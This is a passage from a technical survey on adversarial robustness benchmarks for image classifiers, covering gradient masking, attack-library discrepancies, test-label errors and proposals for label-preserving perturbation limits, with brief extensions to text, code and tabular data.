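Recent work has moved from all possible classifiers to the kinds of networks people use. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional networks with random parameters have adversarial examples at any fixed depth, with no restriction on width. An earlier proof by Daniely and Shacham covered random networks without convolution in which each layer is narrower than the one before. The new proof again uses an isoperimetric inequality, this time on the set of rotations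 in d dimensions. The result suggests that networks are vulnerable before training, but it does not cover trained networks, so it sets no limit on the robustness that adversarial training can achieve.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied trained networks. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs to which it gives that class with more than 90% probability. To sample the manifold for "cat", they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the network is 90% sure that it sees a cat. They then measure how many directions the samples vary in, using the participation ratio:

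dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the samples in one direction. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the result is 10.

The region of inputs that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigned to one class had a dimension of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Real photographs of one class had a dimension of about 10. Salvatore and colleagues argue that volume grows exponentially with dimension, so a network classifies exponentially many inputs as cats that people would not. If the "cat" region fills nearly all of the space, any picture of a dog must be close to it. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional regions, but the regions of the most robust ones still had a dimension of about 250. For some of their lowest-dimensional classes, such as deer at 80, samples from the region began to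 look like real animals.

This account is about the training limit, because all the measurements are of regions that particular networks have learned. If it is right, robust accuracy will level off as long as training leaves those regions much larger than human categories. The recognisable samples are also consistent with the evidence that robust networks use more of the features people use.

The evidence for a causal link is weaker. The samples start as random noise, which varies almost equally in all 3,072 directions. If an ordinary network becomes 90% confident after a tiny change, the samples remain almost pure noise and their measured dimension stays near 3,072. In that case, a high dimension and a short distance from noise are largely the same observation, but the paper treats their correlation as a separate test. The 90% threshold also affects robust and ordinary networks differently,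 because robust ones are typically only 60% to 70% confident on the test images they classify correctly.

The paper's mathematical model treats the region as an ellipsoid. Increasing the ellipsoid's dimension reduces its squared distance to a random point from about 500 to about 50. The remaining distance is about 7, four times the largest ℓ2 change that the ℓ∞ benchmark allows. The model therefore shows that a higher dimension brings the region closer to a random point, but it doesn't explain failures at 8/255.

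The comparison with people is also uneven, because the human figure comes only from natural photographs, though people recognise cats in noisy and distorted pictures too, while the network's figure covers every input it would accept. A classifier that withstands every 8-step change must accept a full 3,072-dimensional box around each cat it labels correctly. The region it accepts as "cat" can have a low participation ratio only if it is thin in most directions and much longer in a few. None of the 18 networks was trained to make its regions thinner, so the most direct test would be to train one that way and see whether its AutoAttack score rises.

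## Weak attacks and wrong test labels

Weak attacks make a robust accuracy score too high, while wrong test labels usually make it too low, so of the two, only wrong labels can help explain a ceiling below 100%.

### Gradient masking

PGD and three of the four attacks in AutoAttack follow the gradient of the loss. Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients do not point towards the small changes to a picture that would fool it. The attack then fails even though such changes exist, and the tester counts the picture as robust.

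Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of eight evenly spaced levels, about 36 steps apart, before classifying the picture. A tiny change to a pixel value almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD's updates leave the picture unchanged. But a change of 8 steps can push many values over a rounding threshold (about 44% if they are spread evenly), and each of those then jumps by 36 steps. An attacker can get around the rounding by leaving it out when computing the gradient and putting it back when testing the result.

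Athalye, Carlini and Wagner developed this technique for rounding and similar operations in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They found that randomness can also hide gradients, which an attacker can overcome by averaging the gradient over many random runs. Very long chains of computation can hide gradients too, because the gradients grow or shrink until they are useless. Of nine defences accepted at a major 2018 conference, seven relied on one of these effects. The new attacks broke six of them completely and one partly. Under these attacks, the four of these seven tested on CIFAR-10 kept between 0% and 9% accuracy, while Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training kept 47%.

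Some reported scores are impossible. If an attacker can change every pixel value by up to half the brightness range, any picture can be turned the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The published evaluation of a defence called Sabre reported 92.66% accuracy at that budget. It also reported that attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 succeeded only 11% of the time. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) showed that the evaluation code had replaced a usable gradient with a much worse one. Correcting one line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%, and Carlini then broke three revised versions.

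### A fall from 62% to 11%

The network in Fort's lecture demonstration had a design that scored well on AutoAttack. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained networks with the defence's public code and attacked them at 8/255. The defence adds random noise to its multi-resolution copies of the picture. It combines the layers' predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which rescales the scores and takes the third-highest for each class instead of the average.

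The team improved the attack in stages:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD computed on a version that averages the layers, then applied to the real defence | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random changes | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |
| Best result for each picture from this attack and a second one | 10.9% |

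The last figure comes from 100 test pictures, so its margin of error is about 6 points, which is small compared with the 51-point drop from the AutoAttack score. RobustBench excludes networks that behave randomly, so this kind of failure should not affect its rankings.

The result weakens the evidence from Fort's demonstration, in which the audience made the same mistakes as the network on two attacked pictures. Some of the perturbations that Zhang and colleagues found contained recognisable features of the new class, but others did not. The defence's makers had also cited recognisable features as a sign of robustness, but a network can evidently produce them and still be easy to attack.

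The first version of the study had the opposite fault: its attack could exceed its budget. The attack ran in several stages and measured the change at each stage from the previous stage's output, so the total change could be ten times the limit. This makes robust accuracy look too low and could create a false ceiling. Testers can rule it out by saving the attacked pictures and measuring the changes with a separate program, as the team did for the corrected version.

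### One attack in different software libraries

Even a well-known attack can be weak if it is implemented badly. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. Each implementation could make at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both predictions and gradient computations.

The team drew a curve of accuracy against perturbation budget for each attack. They also drew one for an imaginary best attack, which used the smallest successful change that any implementation had found for each picture. They then calculated

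optimality = (R − area under the attack's curve) / (R − area under the best curve)

where R is the network's clean accuracy times the largest budget on the plot. If R is 9, the best curve has an area of 3 and the attack's curve has an area of 3.6, the optimality is 5.4/6, or 90%.

APGD is the self-adjusting form of PGD that AutoAttack uses. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ norm, APGD's optimality was 97.5% in its original code and 77.5% in the ART library. With the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values, it was 90.9% in the original code and about 26% in ART. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) repeats the ℓ1 figures without naming the norm, so readers could easily mistake them for a result about the standard benchmark.

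The team traced the ℓ1 gap to ART's default of starting APGD from five random points instead of one, which uses up the allowed passes before the attack can try smaller budgets. With unlimited passes, the gap would probably shrink. The original code is not always best either. On ImageNet with the ℓ∞ norm, it reached only 39.1%, compared with 97% for the AdvLib library, which uses a different loss by default.

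Optimality is measured over a range of budgets, so a 20-point fall in optimality does not mean that robust accuracy at 8/255 is 20 points too high. These differences still make it risky to compare scores that two papers obtained with different software. RobustBench avoids much of this problem by running the same set of attacks on every model. No single attack reached 100% optimality, which also supports using several together.

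### How much AutoAttack misses

To find out how many breakable pictures AutoAttack leaves behind, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, ran 17 attacks one after another on ten leading CIFAR-10 models. The first was a new attack that tries to increase

(probability of the most likely wrong class) − (probability of the right class)

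For nine of the models, the 17 attacks together gave a robust accuracy 0.07 to 0.18 points lower than AutoAttack did, a difference of 7 to 18 images out of 10,000. For the tenth model, which mixes a robust network with an ordinary one, robust accuracy was 0.99 points lower, at 67.07% instead of 68.06%.

Adding more attacks soon made little difference. On the 2023 network trained with 50 million synthetic pictures, the new attack alone lowered accuracy to 70.67%, and the other 16 fooled the network on only 11 more pictures. This suggests that more attacks of this type would find few additional errors. However, all 17 use gradients, so they could all miss the same errors.

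The 73.71% network was not among the ten. If AutoAttack overstates its robustness by a similar amount, the stronger attacks would lower its score to about 73.5% or 73.6%. RobustBench also lists the lowest known score for each model. Where another attack has beaten AutoAttack on a single adversarially trained network without added components, the difference is only 0.01 to 0.13 points. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) introduced an attack that beat AutoAttack on every robust model tested, but it lowered the score of RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leader only from 42.67% to 42.66%.

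Networks with added components are less predictable. The MeanSparse version of the 73.71% network lost about 2 points, and another model that uses MeanSparse fell from 72.08% to 68.94%. A third model, which adds a block based on differential equations, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers also tried attacks computed on the plain network it was built from. A gain of a few points from a new component should therefore count as progress towards the ceiling only if it holds under an attack designed for that component.

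Certificates could show how much an attack overstates a network's robustness, but they are tight only for networks that are easy to verify. One small network on the leaderboard scores 32.64% on AutoAttack and has a certified accuracy of 32.24%, so AutoAttack overstates its robustness by at most 0.4 points. However, its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, and the leading networks have no certificates this close to their attack scores.

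All these corrections lower the ceiling, but a plateau of 90% under AutoAttack would fall only to about 89.8%. Bartoldson and colleagues based their prediction of 90% on 40-step PGD, a slightly weaker attack. If the gap between the two attacks stayed the same at the limit, their prediction would correspond to about 89% on the leaderboard.

### Wrong labels in the test set

Each wrong label in the 10,000-picture test set can lower a network's accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, whatever the perturbation budget.

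*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated how common wrong labels are in the test sets of ten datasets. An algorithm flagged labels that were probably wrong, and people then checked them. The average error rate was at least 3.3%. It was about 0.54% for CIFAR-10, or 54 test pictures, and about 6% for ImageNet. These are lower bounds because the algorithm may have missed some errors.

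The true rate of wrong test labels in CIFAR-10 is probably not much higher. The best ordinary classifiers' predictions differ from only about 50 of the 10,000 test labels. If several hundred labels were wrong, these classifiers would have to predict most of those wrong labels on images they had never seen.

Correcting 54 labels could raise a 90% ceiling to 90.5% at most, about a twentieth of the distance to 100%. The real gain would probably be smaller, since a network sometimes predicts the same wrong label and is scored as correct. The study found that removing or correcting the errors did not change the ranking of models on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the same calculation gives a maximum gain of 6 points, so wrong labels could matter much more there.

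Some of the mislabelled pictures may already be among the 7.3% of test pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues counted as invalid. If a picture of a cat is labelled "dog" and the network answers "cat", AutoAttack normally returns the picture unchanged. Raters who also see a cat will not answer "dog", so the picture counts as invalid. Adding 0.5 points for wrong labels to 7.3 points for invalid pictures could therefore count some pictures twice.

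### Labels on which people disagree

A label can also be uncertain without being wrong. In CIFAR-10H, Peterson and colleagues' set of repeated labels, people disagreed about more than a third of the test pictures, but mostly only slightly. The average label uncertainty, by Zhang and Evans's measure, was below 0.1, which means that on average fewer than 9% of answers differed from the assigned label, or fewer than 5% if the people who disagreed about a picture all named the same other class.

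If each test label were the answer of one randomly chosen person, a 5% error rate would make about 500 labels wrong and lower the ceiling by about 5 points. The actual labels are far more reliable, with an estimated 54 errors.

Uncertain pictures can still lower a network's accuracy because they are easier to attack. A picture that 60% of people call a cat may need only a small change before most call it a dog. In Zhang and Evans's experiment with skipped pictures, the rise in accuracy implies that the network had failed on about 170 of the 200 most uncertain pictures. At its average failure rate it would have failed on about 80, so the uncertainty accounts for roughly 0.9 points of its error.

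A network that failed on all 200 pictures would lose 2 points, and these pictures probably also include most of the wrong labels. Pictures with less uncertain labels could add to the loss, but the loss is still a small part of the missing 10 points and far below what Zhang and Sun's Bayes-error bound implies.

### Wrong labels in the training set

A wrong label in the training data can affect more than one picture. In the earlier example, class A is spread evenly from −1 to 0, class B is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the budget is 0.1. Suppose one training point at −0.5 is mislabeled B.

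An ordinary network can memorise this point by answering B in a very narrow gap around −0.5, which adds almost no ordinary error. But an attacker can move any input between −0.6 and −0.4 into the gap, which adds 10 percentage points of robust error. An adversarially trained network that memorises the point must answer B everywhere from −0.6 to −0.4. This adds 10 points of ordinary error. An attacker can move any input between −0.7 and −0.3 into that region, so the robust error rises by 20 points.

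Label noise can therefore add much more error once perturbation regions are included. Zhang and Sun used a blurred distribution based on the same idea.

On CIFAR-10, however, the regions do not overlap in this way. For an overlap, a wrongly labelled training picture would have to lie within 16 steps of a test picture with a different label. Yang and colleagues found that the closest training and test pictures with different labels were 56 steps apart, and they used the labels as given, mistakes included. Wrong labels could still do harm if the network learned a false pattern from them and applied it to pictures further away.

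Nearly all the training pictures for the 73.71% network were synthetic, and hundreds of millions of their labels were never checked by a person. Any errors in those labels would lower the training limit without affecting what a better-trained classifier could achieve. Researchers could measure the effect by changing a known share of the labels, training one network normally and another adversarially, and comparing how much accuracy each loses.

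The table compares the estimated effects on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The label rows overlap with one another and with the row for invalid images, so the effects cannot be summed.

| Fault | Effect on the score | Estimated size on CIFAR-10 | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack misses damaging changes, plain adversarially trained networks | Raises it | 0.07 to 0.18 points | Xie and colleagues |
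| Gradient masking, leaderboard models with added components | Raises it | about 2 to 7 points in the three cases above | RobustBench |
| Gradient masking, "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" | Raises it | about 51 points | Zhang and colleagues |
| Attack exceeds its budget | Lowers it | no estimate for the leaderboard | none |
| Wrong test labels | Usually lowers it | up to about 0.5 points | *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* |
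| The 200 most uncertain test labels | Lowers it | about 0.9 points for one network, at most 2 | calculation from Zhang and Evans's results |
| Wrong training labels | Lowers the training limit | unknown | none |
| Invalid adversarial images | Lowers it for classifiers that agree with people | about 7.3 points | Bartoldson and colleagues |

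## Benchmarks rebuilt to keep only label-preserving perturbations

Invalid adversarial images have the largest estimated effect of the faults that can lower a CIFAR-10 score, about 7.3 points. On a benchmark that allows only label-preserving perturbations, a classifier that labels every picture as people do would score 100%. If invalid images cause the plateau, scaling laws fitted to scores on such a benchmark should level off much closer to 100%. Nobody seems to have refitted them this way, but researchers have proposed several ways to build such a benchmark and have rescored some existing networks.

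### Deleting pictures that become invalid

When Bartoldson and colleagues deleted the 727 invalid images, their best network's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49%. They based the deletions on people's labels for the attacked images themselves, but they rescored only one network, so the effect on rankings is unknown.

We can also use the deleted pictures to roughly predict where accuracy would plateau. A network that scores 90% on the standard test fails on 1,000 of the 10,000 pictures. If those failures include all 727 deleted pictures, it gets 9,000 of the remaining 9,273 right, or 97%. If none of its failures were deleted, it scores 89%. Deletion would close most of the gap to 100% only if a much better network still failed on most of the deleted pictures.

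The deletions favour the network that was used to choose them. It failed on all 727 pictures, so deleting them removes none of its correct answers, whereas any other network loses every correct answer it gave on them. For example, Wu and colleagues' vision transformer scores 74.97% on the standard test, against 73.71% for the network used to choose the deletions. On the shortened test the transformer could score anywhere from 73.0% to 80.8%, and it would fall behind if it had classified more than 126 of the deleted pictures correctly. A separate list for each network would avoid this bias, but each network would then be tested on a different set of pictures, and people would have to label thousands of pictures each time.

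Deleting a picture can also hide a real failure, because AutoAttack stops searching once it fools the network, and a different perturbation might have fooled the network while leaving the class clear. A fairer repair would keep the picture, forbid the invalid perturbation and search again. The network would then score between 73.71% (if the new search succeeded on all 727 pictures) and 80.98% (if it failed on all of them). But an attack can try thousands of perturbations on one picture, too many for people to check, so this repair needs an automatic rule for validity.

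### A separate budget for each picture

One such rule would give each image its own perturbation budget, small enough to preserve its class. Addepalli and colleagues call an altered image oracle-invariant if it keeps its oracle label and oracle-sensitive if it does not. Ideally, a classifier would keep the original label for oracle-invariant images and give the new label for oracle-sensitive ones. If people see no class in an image, any answer would be acceptable.

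Labelling every altered picture would cost too much. At 16/255, where some labels start to change, the team therefore used two attacks that search without gradients, Square Attack and Ray-S, as its main test. Such attacks tend to leave the original class visible, while gradient-based attacks on robust networks tend to add features of another class. The table compares the two gradient-free attacks with GAMA-PGD, a gradient-based attack. AWP is an earlier form of adversarial training, and OA-AT is the team's own method.

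| Network and training method | GAMA-PGD, 16/255 | Square and Ray-S, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, AWP | 19.66% | 27.20% |
| ResNet-18, OA-AT | 22.73% | 29.56% |
| WideResNet-34-10, AWP | 23.74% | 30.87% |
| WideResNet-34-10, OA-AT | 26.93% | 35.31% |

Scores rose by 7 or 8 points but stayed below 36%. Rankings barely changed, and among nine ResNet-18 networks, the best and the three worst kept their places. Part of the rise may come from weaker attacks, since a search without gradients also misses some label-preserving perturbations. The team judged from example pictures that the gradient-free attacks preserved labels, and reported no labelling study.

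They also compared networks on pictures grouped by contrast, because low-contrast pictures seem to change class at smaller perturbation budgets. OA-AT's lead over AWP grew as contrast increased. This would be expected if OA-AT mainly improves resistance to label-preserving attacks, but contrast is only a rough guide to how large a change a picture can take before its class changes. The right budget also differs between datasets. For the house numbers in SVHN, they set the limit for imperceptible changes at 4/255, half the value they used for CIFAR-10.

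In *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020) use the dataset to limit the attack instead. Their attacker may move a picture by up to ε, but only within its Voronoi cell, the set of points closer to that picture than to any other in the dataset. Because these cells don't overlap, the attacker can't move two pictures to the same point and force a classifier to choose between them, however large ε is. Kim and colleagues proved that when ε is unlimited, the most robust classifier on the training data is the one that gives every input the label of its nearest training picture.

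Avoiding overlap does not guarantee that the true class stays the same. In the one-number example, the A point is at −0.2, the B point is at +0.6 and the true class changes at 0. The Voronoi boundary is halfway between the points, at 0.2. With a budget of 0.3, the attacker can move the A point to 0.1, so a classifier that always gives the true class still scores 50%. With a budget of 0.5, the new rule stops the A point at 0.2, but that classifier still scores 50%, and the one with its threshold at 0.2 still scores 100%.

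On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the rule would change almost nothing. Yang and colleagues found that every test picture is at least 56/255 from the training pictures of other classes. After a change of 8/255, it is still at least 48/255 from them and therefore much closer to its original. Nearly all of the 727 invalid pictures would remain in the benchmark. People see another class in some of them even though no real picture of that class is nearby. Kim and colleagues demonstrated their method on a two-dimensional example, without rescoring image networks or asking people for labels.

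### Distances learned by neural networks

Another approach replaces the norm with a distance that agrees better with human judgement. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares the internal features that an image-recognition network computes for two pictures. A benchmark can then allow large pixel changes that leave the features similar and forbid small ones that alter them. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses LPIPS in this way and concludes that LPIPS closely approximates the set of perturbations that fool a model but people cannot see.

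Allowing only changes that people can't see is stricter than allowing any change that preserves the label. A visible scratch across a photograph of a truck leaves the label unchanged, but a benchmark of imperceptible changes would exclude it. Such a benchmark could remove the human ceiling, but it would measure a narrower kind of robustness.

A learned distance is also a neural network, so an attacker can fool it. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) notes that neither LPIPS nor DreamSim, a newer distance tuned on human similarity judgements, is robust to adversarial perturbations. In a benchmark, an attack has to fool the classifier while keeping the measured distance small. It may do this by finding a picture that people see as a different object but the distance network rates as nearly unchanged, even if the network agrees with people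 on ordinary pictures.

Addepalli and colleagues found a related weakness in LPIPS without attacking the distance itself. On CIFAR-10, LPIPS failed to separate oracle-invariant from oracle-sensitive images with its standard network, but did so well with an adversarially trained one. They used the adversarially trained version during training to generate attacks that preserve the original class. Leaving it out lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 80.2% to 78.5%.

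Researchers have also tried to make the distances themselves more robust to attack. R-LPIPS applies adversarial training to LPIPS. LipSim trains a network to imitate DreamSim while limiting the change in its output to at most the ℓ2 size of the change to the picture. This limit keeps tiny perturbations from producing large distances, but it doesn't stop a perturbation that changes the class from producing a small one. Adversarial training can have the same gap, because it trains a network to ignore bounded changes, including any that alter what people see. A repaired benchmark that relies on such a distance might therefore keep pictures whose class has changed.

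Image generators make it possible to create perturbations without a distance limit. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a written requirement, for example that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane. A diffusion model then changes features that should not matter, such as the other vehicle's colour, and is meant to preserve the rest of the scene. In one case, changing the vehicle to blue, green or teal consistently led to failures. No pixel budget would allow such large visible changes. The method finds specific faults well, but its results depend on which features the tester explores and on whether the generator leaves the rest of the scene unchanged.

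### A threat measure that depends on direction

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, kept the attack in pixel space but made the limit depend on the direction of the change. A direction is unsafe for a picture if moving far enough along it changes the true class. Their measure, Projected Displacement, is

threat(x, δ) = max over unsafe directions u of [ max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u) ]

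Here ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far the perturbation δ moves the picture in direction u, and g(x, u) is how far the picture can move in that direction before its class changes. The measure is anisotropic, meaning two perturbations of equal size can have different threats. It is also local, since the same perturbation can be safe for one picture and unsafe for another.

For the A point at −0.2, the only unsafe direction is upwards, and g is 0.2. A move of +0.1 has a threat of 0.5, a move of +0.3 has 1.5, and a move of −0.3 has 0. If the benchmark allows only threats up to 1, the classifier that is always correct scores 100%. Muthukumar and colleagues proved this in general. A perturbation that changes the class must point in an unsafe direction and go beyond g, so its threat is greater than 1.

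The proof requires knowing where the true class changes, and nobody knows this for photographs. The practical version uses 50 representative training pictures from each class. It treats the directions towards other classes' pictures as unsafe and sets g in each direction to half the distance to that picture. In the one-number example, the B point is 0.8 away from the A point, so g becomes 0.4 instead of 0.2. A move of +0.3 then has a threat of 0.75 and counts as safe, although it changes the true class.

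With g at half the distance, the threat is below 1 exactly when the altered picture is closer, in ℓ2 distance, to its original than to any of the representatives. This rule is nearly the same as Kim and colleagues' and has the same weakness on CIFAR-10. Dai and colleagues computed that the optimal classifier has no error at an ℓ2 budget of 2, which implies that training pictures of different classes are more than 4 apart. A change of 8 steps per pixel value has an ℓ2 size of at most 1.74, so its threat for those pictures could not exceed 0.87. If test pictures have similar spacing, a limit of 1 would exclude none of the benchmark's perturbations.

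Muthukumar and colleagues tested the measure on ImageNet. The safe changes were 30 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, applied at five levels of severity to 5,000 photographs. The unsafe changes were the full differences between pairs of photographs from different classes. The ℓ∞ norm could not separate the two groups, because heavy but harmless noise can change a pixel value as much as replacing the whole photograph does. Projected Displacement and DreamSim both separated most of the safe changes from the unsafe ones.

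This is an easy version of the problem, because replacing a dog with a fire engine is much more obvious than adding faint features of another animal. The measure also reacts to changes in the background. In one example, corrupting only the background gave a threat of 1.4, while corrupting the object gave 0.68. A variant that uses only the object's pixels reversed the order, giving 0 for the background corruption and 1.78 for the object corruption. The team assumed that the corruptions preserved labels and reported no results from people labelling the pictures.

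They then rescored six networks from the public leaderboard, using AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255:

| Network | ℓ∞ limit only | With the threat limit added |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 25% | 32% |
| Swin-B | 12% | 21% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 10% | 19% |
| ConvNeXt-B-ConvStem | 9% | 19% |
| ViT-S-ConvStem | 5% | 13% |
| XCiT-L12 | 4% | 17% |

All the scores rose, by 7 to 13 points, and XCiT-L12 moved from sixth place to fifth. Muthukumar and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the new limit removes unsafe perturbations. But they ran the ordinary attack first and then shrank its perturbations to meet the limit, which usually makes a perturbation less effective whether or not it was unsafe. They acknowledge that an attack adapted to the new measure would often give lower scores.

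The limit was also very strict. As defined, the test capped both the pixel changes and the threat at 16/255, or about 0.06, even though every threat up to 1 is safe under the theorem. The test therefore excluded many perturbations that are harmless by its own measure. A useful control would shrink the original perturbations by the same amount, regardless of direction. If scores rose just as much, the direction of the changes would not explain the result.

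### Why a perfect distance is as hard as a perfect classifier

All these rules make some mistakes, and Tramèr and colleagues proved that avoiding them completely is as hard as solving the original task. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if every picture is closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class:

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x)

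With an aligned distance for CIFAR-10, one labelled picture from each of the ten classes would be enough to build a perfect classifier. It would measure the distance from a new picture to each of the ten and answer with the class of the nearest one. By definition, the picture from the right class is always nearest, even if an attacker has altered the new picture. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 for two pictures of the same class and 1 for any other pair.

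However, a benchmark needs much less than full alignment. The definition requires a cat to be closer to every other cat, in any pose and against any background, than to any dog. To build a benchmark, the tester only has to decide whether a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. Unlike the classifier, the tester knows the original picture and its label, and can ask people about doubtful cases.

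Partial alignment could therefore be enough for measurement. Suppose a rule wrongly allowed damaging invalid perturbations on 1% of test pictures, and on another 1% wrongly excluded every valid perturbation that fools the network. The score would be wrong by at most one point in either direction, whereas invalid pictures can lower the score by an estimated 7.3 points today. Keeping errors this rare under attack is difficult, because a search that tries thousands of perturbations will tend to find the ones that the rule misjudges. Testing the rule only on blur and random noise is therefore not enough, and people would need to label the pictures that attacks produce under the new rule.

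A fixed norm avoids this problem because anyone can check it by subtracting two pictures and finding the largest difference. It also sets the same limits for every network and doesn't depend on another neural network. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient, which is a good reason to keep the test if the budget is small enough to preserve labels. A network that fails on a change nobody would notice has a fault, whichever measure of similarity is best.

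Testers can also keep the norm without relying on a single budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends finding the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier on each picture, then plotting the share of pictures still classified correctly at every budget. At budgets that change no labels, every error belongs to the classifier. A second curve could show when people stop seeing the original class. In the one-number example, the two curves would have these values:

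| Budget | People | Classifier with its threshold at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 50% | 0% |
| above 0.6 | 0% | 0% |

Between 0.2 and 0.4, the classifier keeps the original label after the true class has changed. Between 0.4 and 0.6, it fails on the B point although that point still belongs to class B. Any one budget would reveal at most one of these faults. For photographs, measuring the human curve would require attacks aimed at people, and nobody seems to have done this for CIFAR-10.

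### Text, code and tabular data

Invalid examples can be much more common in text than in images, because replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied 14 attack methods to a standard set of language-understanding tasks. About 90% of the examples either changed the original meaning or misled human annotators as well. By comparison, 28% of the successful attacks on the best CIFAR-10 network produced invalid images.

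The AdvGLUE benchmark filters out invalid adversarial examples. Language models tested on it still scored far below their ordinary accuracy, so invalid examples did not account for the whole gap. But AdvGLUE consists of examples from attacks designed to fool language models, which makes low scores likely. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which also counts the pictures on which the attack fails.

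In *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025) tested models that complete programs by changing characters, words or whole sentences in the prompt's code, comments or task description. They point out that even a minor edit to code, such as different indentation or an inconsistently renamed variable, can stop it from working. When an edit affects existing code, a tester can check whether the edit is valid by making it to a correct solution and seeing whether the solution still passes its tests.

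Descriptions in ordinary language are harder to check. Liu and colleagues found that models performed best under sentence-level changes and had serious trouble with word-level ones. Some of the word-level failures could occur because the new wording changes the task. If a substitution turns "smallest" into "largest", code that correctly follows the new description will fail tests written for the old one. This is the same problem as scoring an altered image by its original label, and solving it requires someone to confirm that the altered description still specifies the same program.

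Tabular data have explicit rules about which records can exist. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested a model that detects network intrusions from four features of each connection, two of them categorical. A connection has exactly one state, recorded as a 1 in one column and a 0 in the others. An attack designed for images ignored this rule and put values as high as 247,739 in those columns. It changed 81.8% of the model's predictions, while a version that repaired the records afterwards changed 42.9%.

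Their tool, AURORA, gives less weight to attacks that produce unrealistic records. The adjustment cut the first figure from 81.8% to 0.12% and left the second unchanged. AURORA then computes a robustness score by subtracting the average of three percentages from 100. These are the success rate of attacks aimed at a chosen class, the share of predictions changed and the relative loss of accuracy. The adjustment applies only to the first two. The worst-case score takes the most effective attack for each percentage:

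| Attacks | Adjustment for validity | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| Not restricted to valid records | none | 12 (calculated from the published rates) |
| Not restricted to valid records | applied | 73 |
| Restricted to valid records | applied | 13 |

The adjustment made a vulnerable model look robust. It correctly discounted the impossible records, but it did not measure what a valid attack would have achieved. An attack designed for tabular data changed 89.2% of predictions with realistic records and brought the score back down from 73 to 13. Silva and colleagues present the score of 73 as an example of how unsuitable attacks can mislead a tester. Deleting pictures from CIFAR-10 could mislead a tester in the same way.

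Even the score of 13 depends on what counts as valid. The rules guarantee only that a record has a possible format, so its true class may have changed. The successful attack typically replaced one category with another, such as a different protocol or connection state. The altered connection might no longer be the same kind of intrusion, or an intrusion at all. Checking that would require review by a security expert or a replay of the altered traffic, and the study's rules include neither.
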